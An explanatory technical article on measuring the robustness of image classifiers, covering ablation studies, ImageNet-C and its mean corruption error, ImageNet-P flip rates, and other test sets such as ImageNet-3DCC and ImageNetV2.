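# Ablation Studies and Benchmark Metrics for the Robustness of Vision Networks

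## What do robustness and ablation mean for a vision network?

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input and returns a judgement about it, such as the name of the object shown or a box around each pedestrian. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) define the robustness of such a network as its ability to perform reliably under real operating conditions. They list three things it has to cope with: distribution shift (test images that differ systematically from the training images), noisy or distorted inputs, and adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an image to cause an error. Researchers usually find out what robustness depends on through an ablation study, in which they remove or change one part of the network or its training and measure the difference.

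### Image classifiers and ImageNet

Most of this research uses image classifiers, which assign each image to one class from a fixed list. A classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers inside it, until its predictions mostly match the labels on a large set of example images.

The usual list comes from ImageNet. The full database has over 14 million hand-annotated images in more than 20,000 categories, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of vision benchmarks, but few people test on all of it. The yearly competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* made a subset of 1,000 classes the common standard, and "ImageNet" now usually means this subset. It has 1.3 million training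 images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers withhold the test labels, so researchers mostly test on the validation images, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG networks, already did in most of its experiments. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is not the labelled one. Top-5 error is the share for which the labelled class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

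In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole ImageNet validation set and found about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from several classes. Top-1 accuracy on the old labels is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. Correcting the labels barely changes the accuracy of EVA-02, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet (91.33% to 91.38%, leaving out the images with no valid class), but raises that of the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 from 72.54% to 77.64%. Networks trained on ImageNet have probably learned its annotators' habits as well as the objects. Test sets made by altering the validation images have the same label errors.

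### The parts of a convolutional network

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the family of networks that includes ResNet-50, the standard test network and the starting point for many ablations. ResNet-50's basic operation is convolution. A kernel, a small grid of weights, slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies the values under the kernel by the weights and adds the products. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the kernel's pattern occurs. A kernel tuned to vertical edges detects them anywhere in the image.

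The first layers form the stem, which turns pixels into a smaller grid of features. In ResNet-50, the stem has 64 kernels of 7×7 pixels that move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 window. An image of 224×224 pixels leaves the stem as a 56×56 grid with 64 feature maps. Later layers, with kernels of 3×3 and 1×1, shrink the grid to 7×7 and increase the number of maps to 2,048. Global average pooling reduces each map to its mean, and a last layer turns these 2,048 means into 1,000 class scores.

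Two smaller parts between the convolutions are important in later ablations. Normalization rescales the values to keep them in a steady range. ResNet uses batch normalization, which relies on the mean and spread over a batch of training images. At test time it uses averages stored during training, which may not suit an image with unusual contrast. The activation function then applies a nonlinear operation to the values. ReLU, the most common activation function, sets every negative number to zero. Without a nonlinear operation, a stack of convolutions would amount to one linear operation. ResNet introduced the shortcut, which adds the input $x$ of a group of layers to their computation $\mathcal{F}(x)$, so that the group outputs $\mathcal{F}(x)+x$.

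### The parts of a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presents the vision transformer, or ViT, which uses almost no convolution. The network cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$, so a 224×224 image with 16×16 patches gives 196. The stem flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a vector, the patch embedding. The network adds a learned position embedding to each vector, since nothing else records where the patch came from, and puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

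A stack of identical blocks follows. Each block begins with self-attention, which mixes information between patches. For each patch, the network computes a weight for every patch in the image and takes the weighted sum of their contents. A small two-layer network, the MLP, then processes each patch separately, using GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, as its activation function. Layer normalization precedes both steps and rescales each patch's vector using only the values in that vector, not batch statistics. Both steps have shortcut connections, as in ResNet. The classifier at the end reads the class token, which takes the place of ResNet's global pooling.

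A 3×3 kernel connects only neighbouring positions and applies the same weights at every location, whereas self-attention can link opposite corners of the image in the first block and has to learn from data which patches are adjacent. This flexibility can reduce accuracy when training data is limited. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularization, were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. The transformers caught up after pre-training on much larger datasets, reaching 88.55% on ImageNet with 303 million extra images.

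### Four demands on a model

Let $f(x)$ be the predicted class for image $x$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution that supplies ordinary test images with their labels $y$. Clean accuracy is then $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set three other quantities beside it. Corruption robustness is average accuracy on degraded images:

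$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here $C$ is a set of corruptions, such as blur, snow or fog, each weighted by how often it occurs in the world. Those frequencies are unknown, so in practice the test set determines the weights. ImageNet-C, introduced in the same paper, weights its 15 corruption types equally. Because the quantity is an average, a network can fail badly under one corruption and still score well if it does well on the others.

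Perturbation robustness concerns changes so slight that the answer ought to stay put, such as a shift of one pixel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of small changes, and the network's prediction on the altered image is compared with its prediction on the original. Because the comparison doesn't use the label $y$, a network that makes the same wrong prediction every time gets a perfect score, and ImageNet's labeling errors don't affect the score. Real networks still do poorly. When Hendrycks and Dietterich rescaled images in small steps, ResNet-18 changed its top prediction between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

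Adversarial robustness replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The change $\delta$ may be anything smaller than a budget $b$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures its size; with $p=\infty$, this is the largest change to any single pixel value. As written, the formula uses one $\delta$ for all images, but attack methods usually search for a separate one for each image. Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after this search. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) set the budget to a single gray level, and every ResNet and vision transformer they attacked lost accuracy.

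Natural distribution shift makes a fourth demand, and in the same notation it needs only a new source of images, $\mathcal{D}'$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

No function $c$ or $\varepsilon$ produces these images from existing ones. ImageNet-R, for instance, collects paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes. An image of an embroidered dog has no clean counterpart in the original test set, so a drop in accuracy is harder to attribute to any one difference between the two collections.

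### A road camera in fog

Suppose a camera over a motorway feeds a classifier that names the vehicle in each frame. The classifier's accuracy on a foggy morning depends on its corruption robustness. If its answer flickers between "van" and "bus" while the fog drifts and the vehicle barely moves, it lacks perturbation robustness. Installing the same system in a country with different lorries and road markings creates a distribution shift, even in bright sunshine. Someone with access to the video feed could also mount an adversarial attack by changing pixel values by amounts too small to notice.

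A network that answers "bus" to every foggy frame is perfectly stable but nearly always wrong, so stability does not guarantee accuracy. Training for one kind of robustness can also reduce another. Fog is a low-frequency corruption because it lowers contrast across broad regions of the picture, while pixel noise is concentrated in fine, high-frequency detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that training with added Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations improved robustness to noise and many blurs but reduced it for fog and low contrast. A camera chosen for its adversarial scores could therefore perform worse in fog. Under the most severe contrast corruption, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. Disturbing the low frequencies during training instead does not solve the problem. According to *Improving robustness against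 common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), it spoils the natural statistics of the images and can make results on fog worse.

Performance on these demands is often correlated. Across the models that Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images generally predicted how the models ranked on corrupted images and on renditions. But this trend is only weak evidence of how a particular network will perform in a particular kind of weather.

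### Ablation and lesion studies

Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, trace the technical use of "ablation" to the AI pioneer Allen Newell. Newell argued that each part's contribution is often unclear even in an engineered system, and that removing parts is a practical way to learn it. Neuroscientists were already damaging brain regions for the same purpose, in what they called lesion studies. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpreting neural networks, notes that researchers also use "ablation" for interventions inside a trained network. Because usage is inconsistent, it helps to distinguish the two terms. An ablation study is any experiment that removes or changes one part of a model or its training and measures the effect. A lesion study is the special case in which the change comes after training and the network has no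 chance to adapt.

He and colleagues give a clean example of the first. They trained two 34-layer networks, one with shortcuts and one without, matched in depth, width, number of weights and amount of computation. Top-1 error was 25.03% with shortcuts and 28.54% without. At 18 layers the errors were nearly equal, 27.88% with shortcuts and 27.94% without, so the results support only the narrower claim that shortcuts help deep networks.

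In a lesion study, Bhojanapalli and colleagues deleted one block at a time from trained vision transformers, so information bypassed the missing block through its skip connection. Deleting almost any single block except the first reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell gradually as they deleted more blocks, and removing self-attention layers reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of MLP layers.

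The two kinds of experiment can rank the same parts differently. DETR is an object detector built from an encoder, which processes the image, and a decoder, which proposes boxes. When its designers trained it without the encoder, average precision, the standard detection score, fell by 3.9 points. It fell by 8.2 points when they read the predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the decoder to be more fragile than the encoder. But when they set half the encoder's self-attention weights to zero in a trained DETR, its box-overlap score fell by 39 points, the largest drop for any part they tested. The two studies used different scores, so the sizes of the drops are not comparable, but the order of importance changed. A likely reason is that a network trained without an encoder learns to compensate for its absence.

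### The outcome measure

In either kind of study, the effect of a part is the difference $M(\text{with the part}) - M(\text{without it})$, which depends on the choice of metric $M$. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) modified a ResNet-50 step by step to make it more like a transformer and recorded ImageNet accuracy after each step. Replacing the stem with one that cuts the image into patches raised accuracy from 79.4% to 79.5%, and swapping ReLU for GELU left it at 80.6%. Both changes barely matter by that measure, but accuracy on clean images can't establish whether they matter in fog.

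An ablation can improve one measure while worsening another. Hütten and colleagues zeroed 30% of the weights in the cross-attention layer of DETR's fourth decoder block, and the classification score rose by 1.3 points while the bounding boxes became less accurate. Someone who looked only at classification would conclude that the layer was unnecessary.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures for VGG-19, with and without batch normalization, show the same thing for robustness. The last three rows are scaled so that AlexNet, a 2012 network, scores 100 on each. Mean corruption error summarises errors on ImageNet-C, the flip rate measures how often the top prediction changes under small perturbations, and top-5 distance measures how much the order of the five leading classes changes.

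| Measure (lower is better) | VGG-19 | VGG-19 with batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error on clean images (%) | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| Mean corruption error | 88.9 | 81.6 |
| Mean flip rate | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Mean top-5 distance | 78.6 | 80.5 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that batch normalization made the network more robust to corruptions but less robust to perturbations. The second conclusion rests on the top-5 distance, since the mean flip rate improved slightly. The flip rate improved from 75 to 67 under Gaussian noise but worsened from 41 to 45 when the image slid sideways, so the mean depends on how many perturbations of each kind the test set contains.

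## How is ImageNet-C built, and how is a model scored on it?

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation images. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program for each of 15 kinds of corruption and ran it over all 50,000 images at five strengths. This produced 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million test images. The usual score, the mean corruption error (mCE), compares a network's mistakes on these images with AlexNet's.

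### Fifteen corruptions in four families

The noise family contains Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which scatters coloured specks like those caused by bit errors. The four blurs imitate an out-of-focus lens, a frosted glass pane, a fast-moving camera and a camera that moves quickly towards the object. The weather family contains snow, frost on the lens, fog and brightness. The digital family contains changes of contrast, elastic transformations (which stretch or squeeze small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

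The corruption families are loosely defined. For example, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, count brightness as digital. The grouping doesn't affect the score, which averages over the 15 corruption types.

Where possible, the programs add randomness so that, for example, each image gets a different fog cloud. Severity runs from 1 to 5, but the same level can lower accuracy much more for one corruption than for another. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report accuracies for Inception v3, a convolutional network, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Between severity 1 and severity 5, its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 9.7% under the contrast corruption, but only from 67.3% to 51.0% under fog.

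The suite is broad because a remedy for one corruption can worsen a model's performance on others. When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a noise-removing filter in front of ResNet-50, its mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the filter also smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise.

### The rule against training on the test corruptions

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a network handles image corruptions it has not seen before, much as people handle a new photo filter. Networks may therefore train on ImageNet and any other dataset, but should not train on the test corruptions. The first version of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The final version only discourages it and asks researchers to state clearly if they have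 done so. It permits cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise. Uniform noise looks much like Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions, so the line between permitted and discouraged distortions is somewhat arbitrary.

ImageNet-C has four extra corruptions for development, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. A researcher choosing between two strengths of data augmentation can compare them on these four and keep the other 15 for the final test.

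The rule is easy to break by accident. For *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), Fischer and Alemi trained networks with AutoAugment, a set of image alterations chosen by an automated search. They later learned that its standard settings for small images include brightness and contrast changes, and warned readers not to compare the resulting scores directly with those in other work.

### CIFAR-10-C

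Those small images came from CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. Its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, includes the four extra corruption types, for a total of 19. The official release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), stores each corruption type in one file, which starts with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same images at severity 5.

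Experiments on CIFAR-10-C are fast and take little compute, but the first version of the ImageNet-C paper warned that results on 32×32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. They can still show the size of the trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to contrast changes. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with strong Gaussian noise, its accuracy rose from 53.3% to 84.5% under impulse noise but fell from 92.2% to 41.5% under the contrast corruption. Its average accuracy over all corruptions fell from 76.3% to 74.7%.

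### From error rates to mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The calculation begins by averaging over the five severities:

$$\bar{E}^f_c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}$$

Dividing by the same average for AlexNet gives the corruption error, which papers usually multiply by 100:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\bar{E}^f_c}{\bar{E}^{\text{AlexNet}}_c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

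The mCE is the mean of the 15 corruption errors:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

The table applies this to ResNet-50. The first two columns of numbers come from Hendrycks and Dietterich. Multiplying them gives ResNet-50's own error rate, in the last column, to within about half a percentage point.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 corruption error | ResNet-50 error (%) |
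|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 55 |
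| Pixelate | 71.8 | 77 | 55 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 47 |

The 15 rounded corruption errors add up to 1,153, for an average of 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7 because Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged the unrounded values.

ResNet-50 improves on AlexNet most under brightness and least under glass blur. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of the brightened images and ResNet-50 about 32%, which is 43% fewer mistakes. Under glass blur, the error rates are 82.6% and about 74%, a reduction of only 11%. On clean images, they are 43.5% and 23.9%, so ResNet-50 makes 55% as many mistakes as AlexNet, almost the same as the 57% for brightness. Most of ResNet-50's advantage on brightened images is therefore one it already had on clean images. For this reason, a variant called relative mCE subtracts each model's clean error before taking the ratio.

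### What dividing by AlexNet's error does

Dividing by AlexNet's error is a way to adjust for some corruptions destroying more of the image than others, but it also gives the corruptions unequal weights. If a network's error under brightness falls by one percentage point, its corruption error falls by $1/0.565 \approx 1.77$ and its mCE by 0.118. The same improvement under impulse noise lowers the mCE by only 0.072. Brightness therefore has 1.6 times the weight of impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer mistakes on brightened images.

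This can change a ranking. Suppose network A has 4 points less error than network B under brightness, 5 points more under impulse noise, and the same error under every other corruption. B has the lower average error, but A has the lower mCE, since $4 \times 0.118$ is more than $5 \times 0.072$.

A plain average of error rates weights every corruption equally. For ResNet-50 it is about 61%, so the network classifies about 39% of the corrupted images correctly. Misreading the mCE of 76.7 as an error rate would put that accuracy at 23%. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline could replace AlexNet, and that with one that is always wrong, the mCE equals the plain average. Fischer and Alemi report both numbers, including an average error of 61.5% and an mCE of 77.7 for one of their ResNet-50 models.

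The mCE can also exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a very small network, is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but has an mCE of 104.4. Its worst result is 134 on JPEG compression, which means it misclassifies about 81% of those images.

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

To measure perturbation robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, which turns each validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames. It has ten perturbations: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. In most sequences, each frame slightly alters the previous one. In translation, for example, the image shifts sideways one pixel at a time. But the noise sequences start with the clean image, and each later frame is that image with fresh noise.

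The flip probability is the share of steps at which the top prediction changes. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, where $x^{(i)}_j$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ with } j<n \text{ and } f(x^{(i)}_{j+1})\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j})}{m\,(n-1)}$$

The denominator is the total number of steps from one frame to the next. Suppose the motorway camera's picture brightens over six frames and the classifier predicts van, van, bus, bus, bus, van. There are five steps and two changes, so the flip probability is 2/5, or 40%. The frames in a noise sequence have no natural order, so each later prediction is compared with the one for the clean first frame. The same six predictions would give 3/5, or 60%, because three of them differ from the first "van".

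A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, expressed as a percentage. On the scaling sequences, ResNet-18's flip probability is 15.6% and AlexNet's is 23.53%, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 66%. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of a model's flip rates over the ten perturbations.

AlexNet influences the mFR much more than the mCE. Its flip probability ranges from 4.89% for brightness to 30.06% for shot noise, so a one-point change in a model's flip probability under brightness moves the mFR about six times as far as a one-point change under shot noise. ResNet-50 has an mFR of 58.0, with flip probabilities of about 3% for brightness and 17% for shot noise.

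### The top-5 distance

The top-5 distance also registers changes behind a network's first choice. Take the five highest-ranked classes on one frame and let $\sigma(i)$ be the rank of the $i$-th of them on the other frame. The definition in the paper is a double sum, which simplifies to

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|\,i-\min(\sigma(i),\,6)\,\right|$$

The distance adds up how many places each of the original top five classes has moved, counting every rank below fifth as sixth. If the first two classes swap, each moves one place and the distance is 2. If the fifth and sixth swap, the distance is only 1, because the sixth class is not included in the sum. Reversing the top five gives a distance of $4+2+0+2+4=12$.

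The mean top-5 distance is the average over frames, divided by AlexNet's value and then averaged over perturbations. ResNet-50 scores 78.3, a much smaller improvement over AlexNet than on the flip rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich used ranks instead of class probabilities because networks differ in how well their probabilities match their actual accuracy.

A model can improve on ImageNet-P while getting worse on ImageNet-C, so results on ImageNet-P can't replace results on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested stability training, which pushes a network to give similar outputs for an image and a noisy copy of it. ResNet-50's mFR on ImageNet-P improved slightly, from 58 to 57, but its mCE on ImageNet-C got worse at every setting they tried.

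### JPEG files or images made in memory

Two papers can report an ImageNet-C score for the same network but have run different tests. The biggest measured difference comes from the file format. The downloadable images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Researchers can instead run the corruption programs themselves and pass the images to the network without saving them as files.

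Ford and colleagues did both with two Inception v3 networks, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network classified 57% of the images correctly in memory and 10% from the JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The table gives accuracy averaged over all five severities. The fog averages for the JPEG files were calculated from the paper's results at each severity.

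| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, in memory | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Gaussian noise, JPEG files | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Fog, in memory | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Fog, JPEG files | 52.4 | 52.3 |

As an ablation of noise training, this experiment gives different results in memory and on the JPEG files. In memory, the model trained on noise gains 27 points under Gaussian noise and loses 6 in fog. On the JPEG files, it gains less than 4 points under Gaussian noise and loses almost nothing in fog. At the lowest fog severity, it loses 2.1 points in memory but gains 1.6 on the files. Compression probably alters the fine grain of the noise enough that it no longer resembles the noise used in training.

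The benchmark's code repository, as reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommends the JPEG files because they are identical for everyone. They are also arguably more realistic, since most cameras compress a picture after the sensor has added its noise. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) scored corruptions both ways in its collection of 204 models. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its files store pixel values without lossy compression.

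### Image size and the AlexNet reference

The leaderboard in the same repository uses images of 224×224 pixels, and there are separate editions for smaller images and for Inception networks, which normally take 299×299. Resizing an image after corrupting it changes the corruption. Shrinking a noisy picture averages neighbouring pixels and removes some noise, while a blur of fixed width covers a smaller part of a larger picture. The effect of resizing on the mCE is harder to determine than that of file format, because it probably differs between corruptions. Resizing may also explain some of the gap that Ford and colleagues found, if they ran Inception v3 on the 224-pixel files.

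AlexNet's error rates also depend on the pipeline. Fischer and Alemi note that papers have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and they took their AlexNet values from an earlier study rather than the original paper. If every AlexNet error were 5% lower, ResNet-50's mCE would rise from 76.7 to 80.7 without any change in ResNet-50.

In practice, papers seem to have used similar AlexNet reference errors. Dividing a model's average error by its mCE roughly gives AlexNet's average error, which was 78.9% in the original paper. The same calculation gives about 79% for Fischer and Alemi's ResNet-50 and for the results of Wang and colleagues, who rescored many networks in a single framework.

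Scores can differ by more when papers use different versions of the same network. Wang and colleagues report an mCE of 68.0 for ResNet-50, almost 9 points below the original 76.7. Their version has a clean accuracy of 80.1%, against 76.1% for the original, so it must have been trained differently. Researchers who take an ablation's baseline from an older paper could therefore credit a new component with an improvement that came from the training recipe.

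### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The repository's leaderboard lists an mCE of 53.6 for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. Its clean error is 24.2%, slightly worse than the original network's 23.9%, so the 23-point improvement in mCE does not come from better accuracy on clean images.

Newer architectures and larger training sets lower the mCE further. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the best network trained only on ImageNet is MViTv2-L, a transformer with an mCE of 41.9. BEiTv2-L, a transformer first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, reaches 28.6. It classifies 77.8% of the corrupted images correctly, a higher accuracy than the original ResNet-50 achieved on clean images.

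*DINOv3* (2025) presents a network trained on images without labels. With its weights frozen and only a linear classifier trained on top, the network was more robust on ImageNet-C than all the others in the paper's comparison. Web images used for training may contain similar blur, noise and compression, so for models trained on them, a low mCE is weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar damage than it was for ResNet-50.

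Many recent studies use the corruptions or the formula without running the original test. *SwordBench* (2026), which studies ways of steering a network's internal representations, uses all 19 corruption types but leaves out severity 5 because it alters the images too drastically. Its main experiments use only Gaussian and shot noise at severity 4. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that glass blur lowers the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by 9.4%. This figure cannot be compared with an mCE because it measures the effect of a single perturbation on accuracy.

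The baseline varies as well. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines mCE relative to any baseline model the researcher chooses. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) averages over 49 corruption types and tests models that answer questions about images. Its best model on the question set MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B, has an mCE of 62.9%, and the best on MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-14B, has 85.0%. Because these percentages are relative to another model's errors on the same questions, we can't conclude that Qwen3-VL-30B is more robust than ResNet-50, whose mCE is 76.7%.

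## Which other test sets are used, and what does each measure?

ImageNet-C applies each effect to existing photographs, ignoring how far away the objects are. Other test sets cover what it leaves out, such as newly taken photographs, drawings, unusual viewpoints and effects that depend on distance. The table lists the main ones for ImageNet classifiers.

| Test set | Where the images come from | What varies | What stays uncontrolled |
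|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-3DCC | Validation images, altered using estimated depth | Focus, camera motion, fog, lighting, sensor noise, video compression | Errors in the depth estimates |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 new Flickr photos, gathered by the original procedure | Ideally nothing | How easy the photos are to recognise |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes | Style and material | Pose, background, composition |
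| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 classes, from web searches | Colour and texture, which are mostly missing | Drawing style and amount of detail |
| Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet photos repainted by a style-transfer network | Texture | Damage to outlines and small parts |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 photos that paid workers took at home | Viewpoint, rotation, background | Cameras, lighting, the particular objects |
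| ImageNet-A | 7,500 web photos of 200 classes that ResNet-50 got wrong | Whatever confused ResNet-50 | Nearly everything else |

### Corruptions that use depth

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) presents 20 corruptions, most of which account for the scene's three-dimensional layout. ImageNet-3DCC uses 12 of them. ImageNet photographs have no depth measurements, so a separate network, MiDaS, estimates the depth at each pixel.

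To imitate a lens focused on one part of the scene, the program splits the picture into layers by depth and sets a region to keep sharp. It blurs each layer according to its distance from that region, then recombines the layers. For motion blur, it turns the picture into a 3D point cloud, moves a virtual camera through it and combines the views, so nearby objects smear more than distant ones, as in real photographs.

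Fog follows a standard optical model. If $R(x)$ is the clean image at pixel $x$, $A$ the light scattered by the air and $d(x)$ the distance, the foggy image is

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1-t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

A larger $\beta$ means thicker fog. If $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre on the motorway, the camera receives $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, of the light from a van 20 metres away, but only 14% of the light from a van 100 metres away. The fog in ImageNet-C does not depend on distance.

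Real photographs with these defects and reliable labels are scarce, so Kar and colleagues compared their focus blur with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial program. On 200 images, the errors of a network that estimates surface orientation had a correlation of 0.80 between the two versions. The correlation with the Adobe version was weaker for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. In a second check, the errors on images made with estimated depth and those made with true depth had a correlation of 0.79. Both checks used indoor scenes, so they are weaker evidence that fog added to an outdoor ImageNet photograph is realistic.

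ImageNet-3DCC uses the mCE, with AlexNet as the baseline, and it ranks models much as ImageNet-C does, with some exceptions. On ImageNet-C, a network trained on adversarial noise had a lower mCE than one trained with AugMix, but the two were about equal on ImageNet-3DCC. An experiment with the surface-orientation task gives clearer evidence that the two suites differ. Further training on ImageNet-C's corruptions lowered the network's error by 10% on those corruptions but by only 3% on the depth-based ones.

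Some of the 20 corruptions turn the camera or hide one object behind another. ImageNet-3DCC leaves these out because they need a full 3D model of the scene.

### ImageNetV2

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the process used to build ImageNet's validation set. They searched Flickr for photos from a similar period and showed them to paid online workers in grids of 48, with instructions close to the original ones. At least ten workers judged each photo, and its selection frequency is the share of them who said it showed the class.

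Every model did worse on the new images, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 67.0% and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%. The models' ranking by accuracy hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

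$L_S$ is the error on the original test set, $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the error on the distribution it came from, and primes mark the new versions. The last bracket is the sampling error in the new test set, which accounts for about one point at most with 10,000 images. The first bracket is overfitting, a risk because researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the old images. Each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas recent models should have gained less on the new set than on the old if overfitting were the main cause of the gap. The most likely explanation is therefore the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions, although this comparison could not detect overfitting that affected every model by the same amount.

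The difference seems to come mostly from how the workers' votes determined which photos to keep. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Version of ImageNetV2 | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 |
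| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

"ImageNetV2" usually means the first version, but a paper that uses the test set needs to specify which version. Matching is difficult because ten votes give only a rough estimate. A photo that 60% of people would accept can get eight votes out of ten by luck, and is then treated as easier than it is. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained. ImageNetV2 therefore mainly measures accuracy on slightly harder photographs of the familiar kind.

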